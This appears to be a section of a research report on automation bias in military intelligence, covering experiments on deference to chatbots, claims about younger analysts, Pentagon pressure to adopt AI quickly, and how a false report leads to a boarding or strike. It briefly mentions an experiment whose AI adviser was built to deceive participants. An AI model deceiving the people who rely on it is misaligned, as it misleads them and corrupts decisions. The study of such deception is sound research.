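Pay and immediate feedback also help people catch errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for participants without pay or feedback. But wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy considerably, from 64 per cent without the chatbot to 46 per cent. Because the experiment combined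 pay with feedback, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

The correct conclusion from the Tolvar evidence is that nobody can tell what the converters are for. Incentives for accuracy may be especially poor at keeping people willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people became less willing to admit ignorance after AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The AI was almost always wrong on the questions used, so the size of the effect with a more reliable model is unknown.

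#### Deciding first, and seeing the sources

Asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer has worked better. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI and software security, summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also recorded their own answers first, and many still gave them up.

The form of the advice may explain much of the difference. In experiment 3, some students saw only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer without an argument. It persuaded 17 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. The West Point cadets, who also decided first, saw only a recommendation too. People seem to stick to an earlier judgement reasonably well when they see only a label such as "hostile", but less well when they read the kind of fluent counterargument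 a chatbot normally provides. An analyst might do better to write down her reasons as well as her answer, for instance that the code covers all static converters and the message mentions no ship, so that she has something specific to compare with the chatbot's argument. None of these experiments tested this.

Explanations and visible sources help under narrower conditions. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking gets harder. A link to the manifest line should therefore help an analyst catch the added word "frequency", but help much less in noticing that the connection between these converters and Tolvar is unsupported. Applying these findings to intelligence citations is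 an inference, because the research concerns AI explanations in general.

### How far the results apply to trained analysts

Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But their subjects were cadets identifying aircraft, who are very different from analysts reading drafts, so most of what we can say about analysts comes from research on other groups.

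Analysts have several advantages over students and online workers. They are trained to question sources, they usually have more than five minutes, and a supervisor may read the result. Some also start out more sceptical. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, reports that experienced cyber threat analysts who knew little about language models gave hallucinations and the difficulty of verification as their main reasons for not adopting the models. But expertise doesn't guarantee that analysts will catch errors. The same review cites a small study in which ten professional threat hunters judged deceptive content to be genuine, and the radiologists' expertise in their own field reduced their errors without preventing them.

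The analyst's task is also harder because a manifest and an intercept may not contain the answer at all, whereas a careful person could work out the answers to the laboratory questions. On the other hand, the adviser in Jones and colleagues' study was trying to deceive people, which an ordinary chatbot normally isn't. Wrong advice probably makes analysts less accurate, as it does students, online workers and doctors, but the percentages from those studies probably don't apply to analysts.

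The biggest difference between the experiments and office work may be how often the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers about half the time, and the radiologists' system was wrong in 12 of its last 40 cases. A current model summarising a short file should do much better. But a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, so better models could leave readers less alert to the errors that remain.

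That would not necessarily cancel out the improvement. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 10 of every 100 reports and analysts catch half of them, so 5 false reports get through. If a better model makes serious errors in only 2 of every 100 and its more trusting readers catch one in five, an average of 1.6 get through. The total falls by about two thirds, even though each error is more likely to reach an operations staff.

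## Do younger analysts trust these tools more readily?

Younger analysts tend to rely on AI tools uncritically, according to several of the anonymous sources in Lillis and Cohen's CNN article about the Chinese ship. This claim comes from a summary of the article, *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026), which doesn't name the sources, give an example or mention any survey or experiment. Torres is paraphrasing, so the word "uncritically" may be hers.

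The claim is therefore best treated as an impression, though it has some weight because people inside the agencies see drafts and mistakes that outsiders don't. The ship episode doesn't support the claim, because the public accounts don't give the analyst's age or experience. Torres writes that the analyst sent the report out "without further verification", but someone of any age could have done that.

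If an agency wrongly believed that younger analysts trust these tools more readily, it might send its new recruits on a course about hallucination and leave out the older supervisors who approve their reports.

### Why younger analysts might only seem less careful

Younger analysts can send out more false reports than older ones because they use a chatbot more often, even if they check its work equally well. Suppose the younger analysts in an office use a chatbot for 80 of every 100 reports and the older ones for 20, and both groups miss a serious error in 5 per cent of the reports they write with it. The younger analysts will then send out four false reports in every 100, and the older ones will send out one. A manager who noticed this difference would probably conclude that the younger analysts trust the chatbot too much. But even if the older analysts missed errors in 10 per cent of their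 chatbot-assisted reports, they would send out only two false reports in every 100.

Managers may also see more of junior staff's mistakes because they supervise them more closely. Different parts of the government also use different AI tools, as The Jerusalem Post notes. If one unit has many recent graduates and a poor chatbot, its errors will look like a problem with graduates.

"Younger" can also stand for several things. A typical 24-year-old analyst is new to the job, has used chatbots since university and opens one every day. An official who sees her make a mistake can't tell whether her youth, her inexperience, her familiarity with AI or her frequent use of it explains the mistake. Less typical analysts have some of these traits without the others. A 45-year-old who joined last year from a shipping company is new to intelligence but would know at once that customs code 8504.40 covers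 phone chargers. A 28-year-old with six years in the job may never have used a language model, because her unit bans them.

The remedy depends on whether the cause is inexperience, frequent use of the tools, or age itself. Inexperienced analysts need more practice with manifests and intercepts, while frequent users may need a tool that makes checking quicker. If age itself were the cause, little could be done until the analysts got older.

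"Trust" is equally ambiguous. Someone can use a chatbot constantly and check every line, or tell a pollster that AI is unreliable and then paste its answer into a report to finish work on time. The claim about younger analysts is about failing to check, so the most relevant evidence comes from experiments in which people could reject a wrong answer.

### What the West Point experiment shows about age

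The closest military evidence is the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians. The experiment was not designed to compare age groups. They limited the civilian group to people aged 25 or under because earlier research had found that age is strongly but inconsistently related to openness to technology. Both groups averaged about 22 years old, and nobody was older than 26.

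The cadets and civilians were the same age but differed by a factor of two, so something other than age produced the difference. An official who had met only the civilians would have thought much less of young people's judgement than one who had met only the cadets.

The cadets also knew more about AI. Their average score on two factual questions about it was nearly twice the civilians', and they scored higher on measures of experience and familiarity. This may be partly because the civilians took part three years earlier. The cadets were better at the task too. In the untimed practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance, since there were only two possible answers. People who are close to guessing have less reason to stick to their own answer when an adviser disagrees.

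Kahn and colleagues also tested whether individual differences predicted who would follow wrong AI advice. Age had no significant effect, though older participants were estimated to be slightly more likely to follow it. But comparing 19-year-olds with 25-year-olds tells us little about how 25-year-old analysts differ from 50-year-old ones. The cadets also followed wrong advice in only 20 cases, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

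The course director emailed 529 cadets to invite them to take the survey for a small amount of course credit, and 45 per cent completed it. The least conscientious cadets may have ignored the email, in which case the whole class would have done somewhat worse than the volunteers did.

### Stated trust and following bad advice

In the same experiment, asking people how much they trusted AI revealed little about whether they would follow its mistakes. The cadets' average trust in AI was very slightly higher than the civilians' (0.61 versus 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the cadets were much less likely to follow the AI into an error. Among individuals, too, the trust score did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

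Answers to the individual statements in the trust questionnaire partly explain this. The figures below are net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

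The cadets liked AI more than the civilians did, but they thought it less accurate and worried more about its dangers. Averaging such answers hides the one that matters most for a reader of the Tolvar report, which is whether she thinks the machine is more likely to be right than she is. A senior official may mistake a young analyst's excitement about a new chatbot for credulity, but the cadets show that people can be excited about AI without being credulous.

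Paul Lushenko, who studies military attitudes to AI, has produced some of the few other surveys of people in uniform. In 2024 he and Robert Sparrow surveyed American military cadets about future war, and in 2025 he published a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which people judged descriptions of a system whose features varied at random. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it. That doesn't fit well with the idea that younger people trust AI uncritically, at least among cadets. But these are opinions about hypothetical systems, and a cadet who favours strict oversight in a survey may behave differently when using a chatbot to meet a deadline.

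### How a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults of all ages in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. They also scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, practical experience and how much the person had heard about AI from friends, family or the news.

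Kahn and colleagues found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

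If analysts follow the same curve, a young analyst who uses a chatbot every day but has never learned how it produces text might be near its peak. An older colleague who has never used one would be at the cautious end, and a recent computer science graduate might be well past the peak. The officials quoted by CNN could then be right about many young analysts in 2026, though age would have little to do with it. They could also be wrong within a few years, as older staff start using the tools and become overconfident too.

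There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the curve. The experiment took place in 2022, when few people had used anything like today's chatbots. Its AI adviser gave a one-word answer, "friendly" or "hostile", and did not argue for it in fluent prose. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions correctly, so the well-informed end of the curve mostly reflects experience and familiarity rather than technical knowledge. The score also doesn't measure how often people used AI. Heavy use might make an analyst complacent, because the tool is usually right, or more alert, because she has seen it produce fabricated information. Neither aircraft experiment can distinguish between these effects.

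### Does experience in the job protect people?

The best evidence for something like the officials' claim comes from medicine, and it concerns experience rather than age. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions presented as an AI system's misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than the most experienced ones.

However, the two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, and experience helped only when the machine was wrong. An intelligence office with a fairly reliable chatbot could therefore go for months without noticing any difference between its new and senior analysts, and discover it only after a bad report.

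The experiment was small, and its participants chose between fixed categories and did not read text from a language model. It is useful as historical background, but it can't give an error rate for analysts who use chatbots. More experienced radiologists also tend to be older, so the result can't fully separate the effect of practice from that of age. Practice is the more natural explanation, because a radiologist who has looked at thousands of mammograms has her own strong view of the image, and a suggestion that contradicts it looks odd to her.

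Similarly, in the Tolvar case, an analyst who has read shipping manifests for 15 years has seen hundreds of consignments of static converters that turned out to be power supplies, so she would probably question the phrase "for uranium centrifuges". If she moved to a biological weapons desk, she would lose most of that protection, although her age and years in intelligence would be the same. Experience may protect analysts mainly on subjects they know. Any analyst would then be vulnerable for a while after a transfer, and agencies move people to new subjects in a hurry during a war.

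Experience can also reduce errors by keeping people away from the tools. The veteran cyber threat analysts who gave hallucinations as a reason for not adopting language models knew little about those models. Because they didn't use chatbots, we can't tell from their record how carefully they would check a chatbot's output. If their managers now require them to use one, they will start out knowing a lot about cyber threats but almost nothing about where language models tend to go wrong.

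### Polls of the general public

Young adults use AI more than older people, according to a 2025 Associated Press poll that Kahn and colleagues cite.

That finding is about use, though, and can't show whether people believe what a chatbot tells them or check it first. An official who judged trust by who has a chatbot open could easily be wrong.

Support for military AI doesn't clearly depend on age. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that men were more likely than women to support lethal autonomous weapons, while age was unrelated to support. But approving of a weapon is a moral and political judgement that has little to do with checking a source. The research is also thin, as only about 11.5 per cent of the papers in the review deal specifically with perceptions of AI or trust in it in the security field.

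### How strong the claim is, and how to test it

The evidence that analysts trust these tools more readily because they are young is weak. The only direct support is an anonymous source's impression, and neither the polls nor the West Point results show that youth itself makes people credulous. It is more plausible that analysts are worse at catching a chatbot's errors when they are new to a subject and use the chatbot often but know little about how it fails. Many such analysts will be young. The mammogram experiment supports the role of inexperience with a subject, and the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn offers some support for the role of shallow knowledge of AI. Nobody has tested either on working analysts who use language models. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and senior officers, and leave open whether these groups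 would do better or worse than cadets.

To settle the matter, a study would give working analysts short files to turn into reports, each with a draft from the same language model. Some drafts would be sound. Others would contain a planted error like those in the Tolvar answer, such as an unsupported link between two documents or a missing "may". The researchers would record which source documents each analyst opened, what they changed and whether the error remained in the submitted report. Other analysts would get the same files without drafts, to show how often younger and older analysts make such mistakes unaided.

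The study would also need separate measures of age, years as an analyst, years on the subject, knowledge of language models and actual use of them, preferably from computer logs because people misremember their own habits. It would have to recruit people such as career changers in their forties and young analysts who seldom use AI. Without them, age and experience would rise together in the data, as they do in the office, and no statistical method could reliably separate their effects. The study should also tell some analysts that a colleague wrote the draft. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI, and if junior analysts defer equally to both, the problem is deference to advice in general rather than trust in machines.

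Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose senior analysts miss 20 per cent of the planted errors and junior ones miss 30 per cent. With one planted error per person, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference:

number per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

Testing each person on several errors would reduce the number of participants needed, but separating the effects of age and experience would increase it. Few outside researchers could recruit that many people with security clearances, but a large intelligence agency could. The agency could also start with a cheaper check of its drafting tool's logs. If the tool links each claim to a source, the logs may already record how often analysts of different ages and experience open those links before sending a report.

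## What makes agencies report faster and check less?

A busy analyst may feel she can't spare the minute or two it takes to open a source link. One of CNN's sources described the false report about the Chinese ship as part of a trend in the US military, according to *'Almost Started a War'* (Novak, 2026). If so, analysts' working conditions are probably a bigger cause than one person's carelessness. Some of these conditions are as old as intelligence work, but others date from January 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its staff to adopt AI quickly.

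### War, data and the race to be first

A former senior military official told Washington Technology that about two weeks into any conflict, a force has worked through its prepared target list and commanders start asking how fast their staff can generate more. Analysts may have had months in peacetime to study a building on the first list, but they may have only hours to study a new target. In the Iran campaign, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and software generated hundreds of the coordinates, according to Military Times, which cites The Washington Post. That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, so each check could take longer than that, but the pace leaves little time for a colleague to ask for another look.

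Urgency also weakens the sourcing rules. Directive 206 has an exception that lets urgent products go out before their full sourcing, and in wartime much of what a headquarters reads could qualify. If an analyst writes her endnotes afterwards, officers may act on the phrase "uranium centrifuges" before she discovers that she has no source for it.

As data grows, agencies also lose another check, because analysts read fewer of the originals. By 2024, American agencies feared that the growing volume of data would overwhelm them, according to Fortune. An analyst with 20 intercepts and an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each, and with 40 she has 12. A model can summarise all 40, but then she will probably open only those whose summaries look important. If a summary leaves out the driver's joke about the swimming pool, she has no reason to open that intercept.

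Competition to report first can make a false report more likely even when most analysts are careful. Suppose five offices independently study the two Tolvar documents, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the ship is carrying centrifuge parts. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 23 per cent. If only one does, the other four will probably send nothing, because few offices would issue a report just to say that the purpose of some converters is unclear. The commander then sees one alarming report and doesn't learn that four offices looked at the same evidence and were unconvinced.

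When any member of a group can act alone, the most mistaken member may decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A race to report first makes the problem worse, because an office that doesn't call its colleagues will usually finish before the others. No public account shows that such a race affected the report on the ship.

### Counting reports, with fewer people to review them

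If managers judge analysts by the number of reports they write, time spent checking can look wasted. An analyst who finds out that code 8504.40 covers phone chargers, and drops her report, gets no credit for the work. Had she sent it, she would have been credited with one more report, and perhaps another when she corrected the first. By that measure, the almost 100 reports that came from Curveball would have counted as high productivity. There is little public evidence on how far agencies reward analysts this way today, so this pressure is plausible but not well demonstrated.

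The evidence on staffing is a little better. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led the early work on Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing intelligence and suggesting targets. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. The Decoder reports that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

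More recent cuts have reached the intelligence agencies themselves. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 per cent, and the Trump administration planned to shrink the CIA by about 1,200 posts over several years. Neither figure shows how many of the people leaving reviewed other people's reports. But a short-staffed office still needs someone to write each report, so skipping the second reader is an easy way to save time.

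### What the AI Acceleration Strategy orders

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI Acceleration Strategy in a six-page memorandum dated 9 January. It issued two related memoranda the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

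In the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and establishes seven projects. One, GenAI.mil, is to give all three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every level of classification. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another is to turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years".

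Most of the orders come with a deadline.

| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Any office that refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal |
| 30 days | Commands and agencies each choose at least three more AI projects to speed up, and hand over catalogues of their data |
| 60 days | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring and developing AI staff |
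| 90 days | The chief digital and AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| 180 days | AI contracts include wording that permits "any lawful use" |
| Six months | Each of the seven projects gives its first demonstration to users |
| 30 days after a model's public release | The latest models should be available across the department |

None of these deadlines is for testing whether a model reports evidence accurately. The objectivity benchmarks come closest, since Hegseth wants "objectively truthful responses". But he asks for such responses in a passage about ideological "tuning", so a model could presumably pass the benchmarks and still invent a link between two documents.

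Testing appears by name only once, in a sentence about eliminating "blockers", where Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" alongside data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. He plainly doesn't want to abolish hiring, so he may mean that the department should remove whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing itself as an obstacle. Either way, he wants testing to take less time. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute, which would include a command's own rule that a second person must review AI-written reports.

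Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. He doesn't estimate either risk, though the strategy has classified annexes that may contain more detail.

The memorandum is addressed to the heads of the combatant commands, including Special Operations Command. ODNI's sourcing directives may not cover an analyst there, so she could be under orders to adopt AI with no requirement to write an endnote for what it produces.

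Funding gives agencies another reason to follow the order. Hegseth tells the chief digital and AI office to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and says these measures should be the main basis for future funding. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A measure of "mission impact" could include accuracy, but usage is far easier to count, and the number of users is the same whether analysts catch a chatbot's errors or pass them on.

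In a speech three days after the memorandum, Hegseth said, "Speed wins; speed dominates." He gave the same office 30 days to define measures of how fast the projects deploy AI and required reports at least monthly after that, according to an official account published by Air University. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past. In a commentary for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano think the rapid integration he wants rearranges who makes decisions.

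### How many people use GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. On 22 September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Roughly 80,000 people in the department used such tools when the second Trump administration began.

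Other counts don't fit together well. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a figure larger than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Mazol was probably quoting an old number, because the total had already reached almost 1.7 million by early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) claims 1.5 million "daily users" in June, which also looks wrong, since Mazol put daily users at about a third of that three months later. Constantin also dates the figure of 80,000 to the platform's launch, almost a year later than Mazol does.

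The most informative figure is half a million daily users. If each asked one question a day and one answer in a thousand was seriously wrong, the platform would produce 500 serious errors daily. Most would probably be harmless, because the department introduced GenAI.mil to help with back-office work, among other tasks, and a false sentence in a travel form is unlikely to lead to a military operation. None of the counts shows how many users write intelligence reports. But Mazol said the department would also spread the latest models to its secret and top secret networks, where analysts keep their intercepts.

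Approval times have varied a lot. An unnamed official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article from August. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the platform only on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), so the strategy has not abolished testing. But security testing normally looks for leaks and ways to break in, and a secure chatbot can still misidentify phone chargers as centrifuge parts when an analyst uses it.

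Newer models are often more reliable, so updating quickly could reduce errors. But an update can also make a model worse in some respects, as OpenAI found when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on blocked tasks. An intelligence office can install a new model in four days, but that is probably too little time to find out whether the model is worse at the task the office needs it for.

### Different tools, different orders

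The department has one strategy, but The Jerusalem Post reports that several officials told CNN AI adoption is decentralised, with different parts of the government using different tools under different orders and safety standards.

Schuler also reported that there is no common standard for verifying AI output, which removes a check that readers might otherwise make themselves. One headquarters might require a second analyst to open every cited document, while another asks only that "a human" review the text. If both send out reports in the same format, an operations officer can't tell which procedure a report went through, and would need to know both offices' rules to decide how far to trust it.

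Orders about which AI models to use can change quickly, as they did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The department banned Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove the products by 1 September, then within a month told them they could wait. Meanwhile, the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model on an "experimental" basis, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, although the Pentagon didn't allow Claude for intelligence analysis. Officials said nearly all military systems that had used Claude had switched to other models.

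The switch to a different model matters more than Anthropic's two restrictions, neither of which would have made anyone check an intelligence report. After the switch, analysts who had learned where one model tends to go wrong had to start again with another, some of them during a war.

The military also cannot count on the companies to check how it uses their models. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company worried most that it had not validated its model for compiling lists of targets. Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the raid into Venezuela on 3 January. The former senior official guessed that each company had at most one or two people on site to help users. The article reported little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring the tools' effects on its staff, and he suggested that the pace of deployment might be the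 reason.

Decentralisation can keep offices from all making the same mistake about the same cargo, which they might do if they used the same model. It also avoids a hurried common standard, which could be a poor one. But offices can catch each other's mistakes only if they compare answers before someone acts, and the race to report first discourages them from taking the time.

### Edmondson on speed, legibility and restraint

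These pressures come from orders, budgets and events. Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, describes another that comes from the software that analysts use every day. His short essay, *Judgment Under Tempo*, appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in September 2026.

Edmondson argues that digital platforms affect how analysts form judgements, as well as speeding up the work of combining and presenting information. Platforms that reward speed and "legibility" can gradually make it harder for analysts to sustain deeper understanding and "epistemic restraint", meaning the habit of claiming no more than they know. This can happen without anyone intending it, because some kinds of analysis do better on the platform than others, and it seldom produces an immediate error.

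A shared dashboard that gives each ship one line and a coloured marker would encourage analysts to report faster and check less. "Nuclear components, probable" fits on the line, while "Static converters, purpose unknown, no established link to the buyer" barely fits and is hard to assign a colour. Operations staff ask about the first kind of entry and invite the analyst who wrote it to brief them. An analyst who writes the second kind gets no questions or invitation, and may try harder next time to reach a conclusion. After a year, the analysts have learned to prefer firm statements, even though nobody told them to.

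Language models fit such a platform well because they produce readable text in seconds and usually supply a conclusion when asked for one. The restrained answer about Tolvar is harder to write and looks less useful.

Edmondson's argument about the direction of the pressure is persuasive but difficult to test. If the harm rarely shows up as immediate error, an agency can't conclude from a low error count that it is safe, and a critic can't prove that it isn't. Researchers could compare an office's reports from before and after it adopted a new platform, and count how often analysts state low confidence or say that the evidence supports no conclusion. A fall in those numbers would support his argument, unless the evidence had improved over the same period.

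His remedy is to make what he calls "posture choice" explicit. In practice, this could mean that an analyst states whether she is passing on a quick first reading or a settled judgement. That would take a few seconds and give the operations officer information that a classification marking doesn't include.

### The case for speed

Intelligence can cause harm when it is updated too slowly. Sources told CNN that the coordinates for the strike on the Iranian school came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that didn't reflect the school's presence, Military Times reports. A tool that compared old target files with new satellite pictures might have caught the change. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also cites sources who hold people responsible. Haste, the usual explanation for the strike, may have contributed too, because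 a force striking 1,000 targets in a day has less chance to notice that one file is years old.

The value of waiting for a check therefore depends on the report. Roughly, a check is worth the delay if:

chance the report is false × chance the check finds the error × cost of acting on it > chance the report is true × cost of the delay

Suppose 5 per cent of urgent reports are false and a two-hour check finds 60 per cent of the errors. The check is then worthwhile if acting on a false report would do more than about 32 times as much harm as acting two hours late on a true one. It is not worthwhile for a warning that missiles are about to hit a base, because a two-hour delay could kill everyone there, and moving people into shelters unnecessarily does little harm. It normally is worthwhile for a report about a merchant ship. At 15 knots, the ship covers 30 nautical miles in two hours and will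 still be at sea when the check is finished, while a mistaken boarding could start a war.

The main weakness of a general order to move faster is that it applies to urgent and non-urgent reports alike. The argument for speed is strongest when a threat is minutes away, but only a small part of what intelligence analysts write concerns such threats.

Officials also cite rivals as a reason to move quickly. American experts think China is six months or less behind in developing the most advanced models, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer responded to such calls by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Chinese firm, Jing'an, that claimed to have used ship and flight data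 to locate more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft within days. American officials doubt that such firms can break into stealth communications, but still find their growth worrying. If an adversary can find a fleet in days, the fleet's commander also needs faster intelligence.

It is harder to tell how far the Chinese military has adopted these tools for its own analysis. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, draws on Chinese military media, research, patents and procurement records, but warns that these don't necessarily represent official policy. A patent application, for instance, may describe a system that nobody builds.

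Competition with China is a good reason to give American analysts the best available models, but a much weaker reason to send out their reports unchecked. A false report about a cargo is no more useful when the other side is also working quickly. If Chinese analysts are under the same pressure, each side has more reason to worry that the other might act on a chatbot's mistake.

### Where the saved time goes

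The best argument for drafting tools is that they save time analysts could spend on checking. Whether analysts use it that way depends on what their managers want. In an invented example, an analyst works eight hours a day and spends three hours drafting each report and one hour checking it. A chatbot cuts the drafting to one hour, and its drafts are no worse than hers. Serious errors remain in 5 per cent of reports after one hour of checking and in 2 per cent after three.

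| | Reports a day | Checking per report | False reports in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 2 | 1 hour | 10 |
| Saved time goes to checking | 2 | 3 hours | 4 |
| Saved time goes to more reports | 4 | 1 hour | 20 |

The same tool can cut the number of false reports by more than half or double it. In the third row, the analyst's supervisor also has less time to review each report. If he has eight hours a day to review the work of ten such analysts, he can spend 24 minutes on each report without the chatbot and 12 minutes with it, because it speeds up their drafting but not his reading.

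Almost no public evidence shows which row describes intelligence agencies. The closest is a study by Xue and colleagues of financial analysts, who used an AI platform to cover more sources and topics while their forecasts got worse. The analysts appear to have used at least some of the platform's benefit to broaden their coverage. But financial firms compete for clients, and an intelligence agency could choose differently.

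The Pentagon's examples are mostly about paperwork. In June, officials boasted of using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The article's headline includes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". If this frees an intelligence officer from a routine report that few people read, she may have an extra afternoon to check a ship's manifest. But Congress is supposed to rely on those reports too, and "do the best you can" is a poor habit to bring to a report about a ship.

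## How does a false report lead to a boarding or a strike?

A commander who believes the report about Tolvar can send a boarding party to look in the crates. If a similar report places enrichment pumps in a warehouse, he can order a missile strike on the warehouse. Several people handle either decision before anyone acts. Sailors who open a crate and find phone chargers learn that the report was wrong, but a missile destroys the warehouse whether or not it held any pumps.

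### From a tip to a search

After the tip, staff find the ship, usually from the position signals that merchant ships broadcast, and track it. Lawyers look for a legal ground to board. A commander approves the plan, though officials in Washington would probably make the decision for a Chinese ship. A warship's crew then radios the captain to ask about the ship's flag, route and cargo. If the answers don't resolve the crew's suspicions, a team boards the ship, reads its papers and opens containers.

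| Step | What it takes from the report | Evidence that could overturn the report |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | The ship, the cargo and the urgency | The manifest and the intercept, if someone opens them |
| Tracking | Which ship to follow | A route that doesn't fit the story |
| Legal authority | The grounds for suspicion | The flag country's records, if the US asks for consent |
| Approval | The danger of letting the ship go | A question that staff can't answer from the sources |
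| Approach | How much resistance to expect | The captain's answers |
| Search | What to look for | The cargo |

Tracking a ship can make a false report about its cargo seem more reliable than it is. When an aircraft finds the ship where the report placed it, the staff have confirmed only its location, which doesn't show what is in the crates.

A search at sea can also be inconclusive. On a large container ship, the team can't reach a container at the bottom of a stack until a crane in port moves the ones above it. Sailors who find 40 converters may have to send photographs and serial numbers to a specialist to learn what the converters are for.

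### From a nomination to an attack

An analyst or planner nominates the warehouse as a target and opens a file on it. In American practice, other staff then validate the target. They check whether the intelligence is sound, whether destroying the building would help the campaign, and whether it is on the no-strike list, which covers places such as schools, hospitals and embassies. Specialists estimate the collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. A lawyer reviews the file, a commander approves the strike, and a crew carries it out.

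| Step | What it takes from the report | Evidence that could overturn the report |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | What the building is | The original sources |
| Validation | The same description, unless someone checks it afresh | New images, public websites, the no-strike list |
| Collateral damage estimate | The assumption that the building is military | Signs of who goes in and out |
| Legal review | The facts to which the lawyer applies the law | An old date or a missing source in the file |
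| Approval | A summary | A doubt that reaches the commander |
| Attack | The coordinates | Civilians at the site, if someone is watching and can stop the attack |

Validation provides most of the protection against a false report, because the later steps mainly assume the file is right and assess what would follow. If the file lists a building as a barracks, the specialists estimate the harm to the houses around it and may treat everyone in the building as a soldier. If the file misidentifies a swimming pool as a military target, the lawyer can reason perfectly and still approve the attack.

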